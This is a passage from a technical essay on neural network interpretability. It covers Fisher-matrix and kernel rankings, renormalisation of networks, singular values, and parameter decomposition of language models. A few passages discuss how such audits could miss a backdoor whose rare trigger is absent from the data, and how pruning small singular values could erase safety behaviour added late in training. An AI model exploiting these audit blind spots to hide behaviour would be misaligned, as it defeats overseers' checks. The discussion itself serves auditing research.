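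The eigenvalues of I rank the directions accordingly. The direction a + b, in which a and b rise together, has eigenvalue 2, and the direction a − b, in which one rises as the other falls, has eigenvalue 0. An analyst who sets the cutoff at 0.5 keeps a + b and drops a − b. Directions with high eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with low eigenvalues are called sloppy.

Howard and colleagues drop a parameter by replacing its trained value with a random draw from the distribution used before training. Raising the cutoff gradually undoes the training, starting with whatever the data constrained least. They describe training as the reverse process, in which data add finer and finer distinctions between models.

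In their calculations and experiment, however, they rank parameters by the diagonal entries of I rather than its eigenvalues, because finding the eigenvalues of a very large matrix takes a lot of computation. They argue that the diagonal is a good substitute when most other entries are close to zero, but that condition fails in the example above. Both diagonal entries there equal 1, so a and b look equally relevant. Any cutoff therefore either keeps both parameters or drops both, and dropping both discards the sum that the data had determined.

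Rescaling ReLU units causes a further problem. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight does not change the network's behaviour, but it divides the diagonal entries for the incoming weights by 4 and multiplies the entry for the output weight by 4. This can change the ranking of the weights. Using eigenvalues would only partly solve the problem, because rescaling would preserve eigenvalues of 0 but could change the others.

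### What the parameter method has produced

Howard and colleagues first worked out the consequences for infinitely wide networks. Across many random starts, the outputs of such networks follow a Gaussian process, so an average and a covariance describe them completely. Howard and colleagues assumed that training changes only the last layer, and derived formulas for how both quantities change as the cutoff rises. For a particular network with cosine units, coarse-graining the parameters, which removes information about the weights, is equivalent to a standard renormalisation of a simple physical field, which removes fine detail and changes the field's mass with the scale. The equivalence is exact, but it holds for an infinitely wide network, which nobody could build.

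They then tested the method on ReLU networks with hidden layers of 10, 10 and about 2,000 units, trained on 200 examples to learn a quadratic function of two inputs. For each network, they calculated the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, chose a cutoff and randomly redrew every weight whose diagonal entry fell below it. As they raised the cutoff, the average error hardly changed until the cutoff reached a critical value, where both the error and the spread of the networks' outputs rose sharply.

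The experiment is one of the few in which researchers have applied a renormalisation scheme directly to the weights of trained networks. It shows that many of those weights could take other values without much effect on the error. But the networks had far more weights than such a simple task needs, so some redundancy was to be expected. The cutoff leaves a list of weights without showing what they do, so someone who didn't know that the networks had learned a quadratic function could not tell from the list.

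The Fisher matrix also averages over data, so it can miss rare behaviour such as a backdoor. Suppose one weight has a squared effect of 100 on the output for one prompt in 10,000 and no effect otherwise, while another has a squared effect of 1 on every prompt. Their averages are 0.01 and 1, so the method would drop the first weight before the second. Using data with many trigger prompts would help, but the auditor would have to know about the trigger.

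### From weights to patterns in the data

The same sensitivities that make up the Fisher matrix can be used to rank patterns across inputs. These are often easier to inspect than combinations of weights. The tool for this is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by asking whether the same weights affect the network's output on both:

K(x1, x2) = Σ (sensitivity of the output at x1 to a weight) × (sensitivity of the output at x2 to the same weight)

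For each weight, the kernel multiplies the output's sensitivity to that weight at one input by its sensitivity at the other, then sums these products over all the weights. In the model y = (a + b)x, the output's sensitivity to each of a and b is x, so the kernel is 2·x1·x2. For the inputs 1 and −1 it is −2, so a training step that raises the output at 1 lowers it at −1.

For these two inputs, the matrix K has 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 4, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0. Accordingly, the model can learn to give opposite outputs to 1 and −1, but not the same non-zero output to both. Dividing the eigenvalue 4 by the number of inputs gives 2, which is the Fisher matrix's eigenvalue for a + b. The Fisher matrix ranks directions among the weights and K ranks patterns in the data, but after this division their non-zero eigenvalues are the same.

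In the lazy regime, where networks are very wide and their weights barely move during training, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines what a network learns. The error along each of the kernel's eigenvectors shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. Real networks are usually outside this regime, and their kernels change as they learn. Jennifer Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposed that the top eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel might still correspond to the features it has learned. Lin presents this as a conjecture to test by experiment, because the theory does not cover such networks.

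The first test used a small network that adds numbers modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours, so 20 + 15 gives 6. Earlier research had found that such networks represent the two numbers, a and b, as waves of 14 frequencies and combine these into waves in a + b, which line up at the correct answer. Lin found two distinct groups of 56 eigenvectors at the top of the kernel's spectrum. The first group matched the separate waves in a and b, and the second matched the waves in their sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second group scored 26.5 for the waves in the sum, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

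The first group was there before training, and Lin attributes it to the architecture and the input encoding. The second group is better evidence that the kernel tracks learning. Its match with the waves in a + b was poor at the start and improved fastest around the time the network abruptly began to get unseen sums right.

A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, provided a stricter test. It solves the same problem with only a few frequencies, which depend on its random starting weights and so cannot be determined from the dataset alone. In the run that Lin reports, the network used frequencies 1 and 12, and leading eigenvectors at several layers matched waves at these frequencies with scores between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4.

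Lin's third test used Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, with 1,024 short passages from simple stories. A grammar tool labelled the word the model predicted next in each passage. Lin checked whether any of the top 25 eigenvectors at each of the model's 18 layers picked out grammatical features such as nouns or the past tense. For comparison, Lin used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most.

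The score is the chance that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Lin used half of the passages to choose the best eigenvector for each feature and the other half to score it.

| Feature of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
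| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, all except the third person. The differences were mostly modest, and the model and test set were small. But these are readable features of a trained language model, and a person can check them by reading the highest-scoring passages.

Lin's result is not yet a coarse-graining in the full sense. Lin started with known labels and searched for eigenvectors that matched them, so the main test does not show how reliably a person could name an unlabelled eigenvector. Lin also points out that the results are correlational, because no experiment changed an eigenvector to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Nobody has bounded how much of the output depends on the eigenvectors outside the top 25. And a feature such as "the next word is a noun" is still a property of a passage, not a proposition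 that the model takes to be true.

### How much a network can learn from its data

In Lin's experiments, the analyst chose to stop at 25 eigenvectors, but theory can predict where an idealised network itself stops. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) study wide networks whose outputs are almost, but not exactly, a Gaussian process. They use a related kernel, which measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together across random networks. They number its eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue down and assume that the eigenvalues λ_k follow a power law, as is the case for many real datasets.

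In the simplest version, a network trained on P examples learns this fraction of pattern k:

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

The constant κ is the noise level in training. If κ = 1 and λ_k = 1/k², a network with 100 examples learns 80 per cent of pattern 5, half of pattern 10 and 4 per cent of pattern 50. With 10,000 examples, it learns 80 per cent of pattern 50, and the halfway point moves from pattern 10 to pattern 100. The halfway point serves as the network's own cutoff, which can be calculated here but is hard to find in real models.

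Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the unlearnable patterns a few at a time, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues, and rescale the rest after each step. They note that earlier coarse-graining schemes for trained networks lacked this rescaling. The rescaling lets them test whether a small departure from the Gaussian process, such as one caused by a network's finite width, grows or shrinks as the description gets coarser.

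In physics, a single exponent usually describes whether a departure grows or shrinks under coarse-graining. One exponent isn't enough here, because the departure links all the patterns to each other and the patterns form a discrete list. Different contributions grow at different rates, so the researchers use a range of exponents, which they call a scaling interval. With the eigenvalues above and a target function that suits them, the interval runs from 3 to 4, so each halving of the number of patterns multiplies the effect by between 8 and 16. The whole interval is positive, so the departure is relevant.

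More data leaves fewer unlearnable patterns to remove, so the departure from the Gaussian process grows less. Two networks that behave differently after training on a small dataset should therefore become more alike as the dataset grows, and both should approach the Gaussian process. This is a form of universality that comes from an actual fixed point. The analysis also gives corrections to scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a network's error falls as it gets more data. It also suggests how to find a small training run that behaves like a large one, which could help engineers choose settings with less computation.

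These are among the most complete renormalisation results for neural networks, since they include a cutoff, rescaling, a flow and a fixed point. But they apply to idealised trained networks that depart only weakly from a solvable case, and they coarse-grain patterns in the network's outputs, not its weights. They give a learning curve, which predicts how much of the target the network will learn from, say, 10,000 examples, but they don't show what each pattern represents.

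### Are small values disposable?

Each of these methods ranks directions or patterns and discards the lowest-ranked ones. Whether that is safe depends on the ranking. A simple option is to rank directions by the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. If a matrix triples one direction and reduces another to a tenth, its singular values are 3 and 0.1, and discarding the lower-ranked direction means replacing the 0.1 with zero. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined singular values in three trained language models.

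One statistical test for learned structure compares the singular values of a trained weight matrix with the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for a large random matrix. Networks start with random weights, so values outside that range after training suggest that the network has learned something in the corresponding directions. In BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, some matrices had outliers at the large end, and several had them at the small end too. The directions with outlying values also tended to line up with the directions in which the activations varied most.

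Staats and colleagues then ranked the singular values of each matrix in Pythia by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero in all matrices of the same type. Removing the largest values damaged the model's predictions most. But in the two matrices on either side of each layer's hidden units, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

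A small singular value can matter if the activations along its direction are large. A direction with singular value 0.1 and activations of size 100 contributes 10 to the next layer, while one with singular value 2 and activations of size 1 contributes 2. Staats and colleagues also point out that in a non-square matrix, all singular values start well above zero. A very small one may therefore mean that training shrank it relative to the others.

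Removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values hardly changed its final accuracy when done before the model was trained further to answer yes-or-no questions, but reduced accuracy sharply when done afterwards. The researchers conclude that this further training, called fine-tuning, works largely through the small singular values. The difference could also arise because a model that loses these directions before fine-tuning has a chance to compensate for them.

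Even weights that look random can be necessary. In a separate experiment on small image classifiers, removing the smallest 20 per cent of singular values had a negligible effect on an ordinary network but clearly reduced the accuracy of one trained in the lazy regime, whose weights had stayed close to their random starting values. The later layers of such a network can come to depend on the particular random numbers in the earlier ones. Removing those numbers as noise because they fit the random-matrix prediction would damage the network.

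These findings are evidence against ranking directions by singular value alone. They do not refute the Fisher or kernel rankings, which measure effects on the output, although those rankings also have problems with rare inputs. The same issue arises for stored facts, which researchers have looked for in another spectrum, that of the loss curvature.

The fine-tuning result is the most worrying one for an auditor, because developers often add safety behaviour to a model late in training. Staats and colleagues warn that removing small singular values from such a model could erase that behaviour, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, a coarse description could predict most of a model's text well and still leave out its safety behaviour.

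## How can weights be split into parts and regrouped into larger ones?

The weight-based methods in the previous section ranked parameters or directions once for all inputs and dropped the lowest-ranked ones, including some that matter only rarely. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of parts and records which few are needed for each input. An analyst can then get a coarser description of the weights by merging parts that work together into larger ones.

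### Rank-one parts

The smallest part is a rank-one matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent. It has a read direction v and a write direction u. It measures how strongly the incoming activations x point along v and adds that multiple of u to the outgoing ones:

contribution = (v · x) u

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such parts in many ways. For example, the matrix that turns x1 and x2 into the outputs 3·x1 + x2 and x1 + 3·x2 can be split into part A, which outputs x1·(3, 1), and part B, which outputs x2·(1, 3). It can also be split into part C, which outputs (x1 + x2)·(2, 2), and part D, which outputs (x1 − x2)·(1, −1).

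| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Needed from A and B | Needed from C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | A | both |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | B | both |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | both | C |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | both | D |

Both splits reproduce the matrix exactly, so we can't tell which is better from the weights alone. Splitting into A and B uses fewer parts per input if x1 and x2 rarely occur together, while splitting into C and D uses fewer if x1 and x2 are always equal or opposite. Parameter decomposition therefore needs data as well as weights to search for a split that uses as few parts as possible on typical inputs. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate computations in superposition.

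### From toy models to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach and set three requirements. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each part should be as simple as possible.

Braun and colleagues' motivating example comes close to a proposition. Suppose a network has a single mechanism, spread over neurons in several layers, that stores the knowledge that the sky is blue. They contend that one vector in parameter space, a list with a number for every weight in the network, implements this knowledge. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact. The example is an illustration, and their experiments used three toy models with known mechanisms, none of which stored facts about the world.

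In this version, called attribution-based decomposition, every part was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of memory. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed, kept the k highest-ranked parts and adjusted them until they reproduced the network's output. But gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a part, and the results depended heavily on k. Nobody knows the right value of k in advance for a real network.

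*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized parts with rank-one parts. It also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test that removes random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts and checks whether the output changes. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones. The paper left the regrouping of rank-one parts into larger ones implicit, because the right groups are obvious in a toy model.

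In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decomposed gradients instead of weights. For each input, they calculated how small changes to the weights would move the network's output towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then looked for a set of directions in parameter space, a few of which would be enough to rebuild each gradient. In a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, they found five directions, one per feature. The reconstruction error was 19 per cent, which they link to interference between features. Shifting the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching feature. These directions describe how the network would respond to small changes, so they need not add up to the weights.

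Adversarial parameter decomposition, the version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, was the first to decompose a whole language model. It still uses rank-one parts, but adds a search for the most damaging way to remove the unneeded parts.

### How the method finds the parts

The method trains the read and write directions together with a second network, the causal importance function. This function takes the original model's activations and gives every part a score g between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word). A score of 1 means removing the part would change the output, while 0 means removing all or some of it should have no effect.

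To test the scores, the method multiplies each part by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

The number r can be anything from 0 to 1, so a part's mask can be anything from g to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays in full, and a part with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The model then runs with the masked parts in place of its original weights, and the method compares its output with the original model's using the KL divergence. There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so the method draws some at random and uses an optimiser to search for harmful ones.

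Five penalties guide the training.

| Penalty | What it charges for | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Changes in output under random masks | Unneeded parts are removable in typical combinations |
| Adversarial removal | Changes in output under the worst masks the optimiser finds | Unneeded parts are removable even in unfavourable combinations |
| Importance | The scores of all parts at each token | Few parts count as needed |
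| Frequency | Parts that are important at many tokens | Unrelated jobs go to separate parts |
| Remainder | The difference between the weights and the sum of the parts | The parts add up to the weights |

The frequency penalty encourages the method to split parts that do unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that a single rank-one part sometimes did two such jobs, one when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a part in two does not lower the total importance, but it does lower the frequency penalty, which is roughly n · log2(1 + n) for a part that is important at n tokens. In a batch of 1,024 tokens, the penalty is about 4,610 for one part that is important at 512 tokens, and about 4,100 in total for two parts that are important at 256 tokens each.

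### Why removal has to work in any combination

Removing all the unneeded parts at once can leave the output unchanged even when the parts explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a counterexample. For every input in the training data, they invent a separate part that reproduces the network's output on that input. They give each of these parts an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all the others. They then add one more part, with an importance of 0 everywhere, to make the total equal the original weights.

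This decomposition needs one part per input and matches every output exactly, but it is a lookup table of the training data. Somebody could build it without examining the network's internals, and it would give no information about a new input.

The lookup table fails once the method no longer has to remove all the unneeded parts at once. On the first training input, the invented parts for the second and third inputs have an importance of 0, so the method may leave them in at full strength, and their contributions would then spoil the output. Genuine parts should be harmless when left in, because the original network contains all its mechanisms at once and still works.

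The stricter test also detects parts that cancel each other out. If one part raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged. Removing only one changes it by 5, so both parts count as important.

A decomposition that passes the test lets an analyst combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one sentence and a second set accounts for the output on another, a model with both sets should still give approximately the right output on both sentences. The analyst can then work up from single inputs to kinds of task. Greenspan and colleagues want a similar guarantee from renormalisation, where changes to the dropped details barely affect the observables. In a weight decomposition, however, the dropped parts vary from token to token.

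Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add small amounts of interference that usually cancel. Suppose 50 of them each add 0.1 to an output and 50 others each subtract 0.1. An unrestricted search could remove the 50 that subtract and leave an error of 5, even though none of the 100 had a real role on that input. In their final evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for one set of removals that does harm across a batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit accidents in a single text.

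### Decomposing a small language model

The language model in the experiment has four layers and 67 million weights. About 28 million of these are in 24 weight matrices, and the rest are in the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 matrices. They allowed for 38,912 parts, and 9,972 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each token, or about 2 per cent.

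Each part consists of a read direction and a write direction, which together contain between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers. The 9,972 parts therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, and are not a compressed copy of the 28 million weights. But an individual token needs only 205 parts, which contain less than 3 per cent as many numbers as the weights. Identifying those 205 takes a lot of computation, because the causal importance function has roughly 540 million weights, going by its published dimensions, or about eight times as many as the model it is used on.

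The next table shows how well the parts reproduce the model's predictions. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. The last column gives the percentage of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What the model runs with | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
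| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The few parts marked as needed give a loss of 2.94, which the original model had already reached after 12 per cent of its training, so they fail to reproduce most of what it learned afterwards. The decline seems modest when measured in tokens, since a loss of 2.71 corresponds to uncertainty between about 15 equally likely tokens and a loss of 2.94 to about 19. Running all the parts together does much better, which means that many small contributions from supposedly unneeded parts are useful in combination.

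The adversarial test gives a worse result. When the optimiser searched for harmful removals for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. At a divergence of 40, the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens to which the original gives high probability. The optimiser could only alter parts that the importance function had marked as fully or partly unneeded, so some combinations of these removals wreck the model.

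Bushnaq and colleagues think a better search during training would improve these figures, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals somebody would perform when studying or editing the model. That is reasonable for an editor, but an auditor who wants a worst-case bound would also need to search for the worst text. The current search looks only for the worst combination of parts on ordinary text, so it would not test a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

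### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to parameter decomposition is the transcoder, a wide replacement layer that imitates one of the model's layers of hidden units while using only a few of its own units at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two approaches by replacing all four of the model's layers of hidden units at once. For the same number of active pieces, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders did, and this held for all three ways they counted the pieces.

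This comparison favoured parameter decomposition, which was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained in the usual way to reproduce each layer's activations. The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the final output too. The best transcoders then raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition's parts with non-zero importance.

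But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's clean activations, and others on activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. Swapping these conditions raised the loss by between 1.6 and 3.5, while the decomposition's error stayed in the same range throughout. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors, which improves their score but makes them less accurate descriptions of how the original layers work.

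Parameter decomposition also seems less prone to dividing a general feature into narrower ones. Enlarging a transcoder's dictionary produced roughly proportionally more active units, but when the researchers raised the number of parts available to parameter decomposition eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). The level of detail may therefore come partly from the network, as Greenspan and colleagues hoped it could, although the analyst still sets the strength of the penalties. However, two runs with different random starts do not find the same parts. The best-matching read directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between runs, where 1 is a perfect match.

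### Regrouping the parts

A mechanism can be larger than a rank-one part and can extend over several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore introduced an explicit way to merge subcomponents into components. It relies on the principle of minimum description length, which favours the grouping that gives the shortest total description of what the model uses across a dataset. For k groups, the length is

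L = Σ_i s_i · (log2 k + α · r_i)

Here s_i is the number of tokens at which group i is important, and r_i is the number of rank-one parts in it. A group counts as important at a token if at least one of its parts does.

The formula combines the length of references to groups with the amount there is to inspect inside them. Specifying one group from a shared list of k takes log2 k bits, so references are shorter when there are fewer groups. But someone who wants to understand a single token without the shared list has to inspect the contents of every group involved, and large groups contain more to inspect. The number α sets the weight of this second quantity.

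Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and two single parts are each important at 100 tokens. Keeping them separate takes 2 × 100 × (10 + α) bits, or 2,000 + 200α. If they are merged, the total depends on how many of those tokens they share. If they share 50, the merged group is important at 150 tokens and takes 150 × (10 + 2α) bits, or 1,500 + 300α. The table leaves out the tiny reduction from having one group fewer.

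| Tokens shared, out of 100 | Cost if separate | Cost if merged | Merging is shorter when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 + 200α | 1,900 + 380α | α is below 0.56 |
| 50 | 2,000 + 200α | 1,500 + 300α | α is below 5 |
| 90 | 2,000 + 200α | 1,100 + 220α | α is below 45 |
| 100 | 2,000 + 200α | 1,000 + 200α | always |

A high α therefore keeps parts separate unless they nearly always work together, and lowering it merges them more freely. At α = 0, the shortest description is a useless one that puts the whole network into a single group, because naming the only group takes no bits.

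The algorithm starts with every part in its own group. At each step it ranks the possible mergers by how much they would shorten the description, then picks one at random, strongly favoring the best few. The randomness helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the point where further mergers stopped shortening the description.

Merging parts repeatedly gives a sequence of coarser descriptions, as in renormalisation. In this coarse-graining, the kept variables are the groups, the map adds up the parts in each group, and the observable is the model's output. Merging does not change any weights, and if the parts can be removed in any combination, so can their sum. Merging therefore adds no error and leaves earlier errors in place. Unlike renormalisation, it has no rescaling and no rule for how the interactions between groups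 change from one level to the next.

Some of the resulting groups make sense. One contains a part from the second of the model's four layers and two from the third, all important mainly on opening angle brackets. Another has four parts that respond to opening brackets, opening quotation marks and the start of links. But regrouping, the step that does most to coarsen the description, is also the one Bushnaq and colleagues have tested least. They rarely used the groups, because they found most single parts readable enough, and they did not tune α carefully.

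The algorithm also has a serious limitation, which is that it groups parts based only on whether they are important at the same token. Many language models contain induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared, this mechanism helps predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Some of its parts act on the earlier words and others on the later one, so they might never be important at the same position, and the algorithm would then not group them. Stored facts could cause the same problem if a model looks up information at a person's name and uses it several words later.

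Regrouping parts only after training also makes the test stricter than necessary, because the optimiser can remove half of a mechanism during training and leave the other half, even if the two halves later end up in one group. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest merging parts during training instead.

They also propose a description with adjustable resolution. The current importance function mostly sorts parts into needed and unneeded, but a different function could predict how much accuracy must matter before each part is worth including. An analyst could then start with a short description that uses only the most influential parts and add more until it reproduces the model completely. This would come closer to the renormalisation agenda, because it would order details by their effect on the output and let the analyst move the cutoff. Nobody has built this yet, and adjusting the threshold on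 the existing scores only moves the loss between 3.02 and 2.94.

### How the model chooses "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". To find which parts produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that preserved it. They also used gradients to estimate how strongly each part influences the others.

The search without adversarial removals found just six parts, in two pathways. One pathway detects that "princess" is female and carries this information to the next word through an attention layer. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These six parts alone give "her" a probability of 0.895 and also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

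The six-part explanation is far from complete. When the researchers let an optimiser bring back other parts in harmful combinations, the probability of "her" dropped below 0.0005. A search that included such combinations found 150 parts, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. Bushnaq and colleagues think the six parts are enough to promote "her" but leave out the machinery that suppresses other words. The six parts also predict "her" more confidently than the model does, which is a warning sign that the explanation may be incomplete.

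The researchers also compared this sentence with "The prince lost". The full set for "his" has 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the set for "her". The search without adversarial removals again found six parts, but the ones that carry information from "prince" are less tied to gender than their counterparts for "princess". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six parts, the model predicted "his". In a separate test, they removed one of the parts that carry femaleness from an otherwise full model, and its top prediction also changed from "her" to "his". They infer that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something in the text contradicts this.

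That inference is a proposition about how the network works, and further experiments could show it to be false. It doesn't establish whether the network represents "princesses are female" as true.

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which separately computes how much every token draws on earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts, each important at more than 96 per cent of tokens, that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Taking out the pair's contribution removed that attention across the heads. Researchers often treat a head as a natural unit, but in this case the useful unit spans several heads.

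### Editing by hand

If a part is a mechanism, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found several parts that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these parts with the direction that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

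They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted to it. The edit is good evidence that they understood that one part, but it does not show that hand editing works in general.

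Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran a stricter test on a 12-layer language model that had memorised two conventional lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They selected two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. When they swapped the write directions within each pair, the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training had not optimised for such swaps, so their success is stronger evidence than the effect of removing parts.

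### Decomposing only what matters

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried decomposing only what it uses on selected inputs. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer language model, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active parts. In the first layer, two parts were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these parts made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated examples.

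The parts work in only one direction. With the link from Woods to golf suppressed, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The part therefore stores something narrower than the proposition that Tiger Woods plays golf.

Two sentences also leave most of the decomposition undetermined, because they produce activations in only a few directions and the parts can behave arbitrarily along all the others. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried decomposing with only the numpy and pandas lines, and removing the resulting parts badly disrupted the model on other text. Their method therefore trains on ordinary text as well. For each matrix, it keeps everything that the chosen inputs never use in one large part that it does not decompose further.

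This method extracted 1,638 parts that the four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. The extraction took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model with only these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it often just predicted "the". An auditor who already has examples of a worrying behaviour could use a targeted decomposition to study it with relatively little computation.

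### Tying parts to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took a different approach to larger models. Their method learns a sparse set of features from the activations and links each feature to one rank-one part of a weight matrix, which switches on exactly when the feature is active. The method trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal does not have to pass through the rest of the network.

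The tests used one matrix from each of three models. In the intruder test, a language model sees four examples that activate one part and one example that activates a different part, and has to pick the odd one out. Overlap measures how much different parts are active on the same tokens. Edit precision is calculated by removing selected parts, comparing the effect on a target feature with the effect on other features, and dividing the result by the same figure for randomly chosen parts. Each table cell gives the new method's score first and adversarial decomposition's second.

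| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test (chance is 0.2) | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.22 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.44 | 0.03 / 0.18 |
| Edit precision (random is 1) | 3.1 / 0.9 | 2.7 / 0.5 | 6.7 / 0.9 |

On the two larger models, the parts from adversarial decomposition were close to unreadable by the intruder test, and edits based on them were no more precise than random ones. Adversarial decomposition has several settings that need careful tuning for each model, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But Cao and colleagues also tried stricter definitions of when a part is active. These filter out spurious activations and should make the test easier, yet the intruder scores on the larger models stayed near chance.

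However, their method drops the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, because these gave mixed or negative results in their tests. This removes the safeguard against lookup tables. The description is also long. In a separate analysis of all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small, they used 442,368 parts. The read and write directions of these parts contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the weights in those matrices.

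The analysis recovered known mechanisms in finer detail. GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once, and earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads take part. Cao and colleagues identified parts within those heads. Removing one pair of parts largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Some parts were less specific than they had hoped. For example, one is active on any token after a name, not just on the token after "John".

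### What makes a part simple?

All of these methods look for simple parts, but nobody has a general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Rank is a poor substitute, since one rank-one matrix can perform two unrelated computations. The frequency penalty handles that case, but Bushnaq and colleagues say there may be others they haven't identified.

Weights do not compute anything interesting without the nonlinear functions between them. Two parts that are each easy to describe might feed the same hidden units, where their joint effect depends on the size of both. A short list of the weights in use can therefore leave a long computation to explain. Similarly, the diagrams of the princess sentence show which parts influence others and how strongly, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone. Early tests suggest that the interactions between parts are simpler than they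 might have been, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence far from conclusive.

The simplicity of the parts matters for regrouping too. The description-length formula treats all the rank-one parts in a group as equally hard to understand. If some take a sentence to explain and others take a page, the shortest description by this formula may not be the easiest to understand.

### What the labels mean

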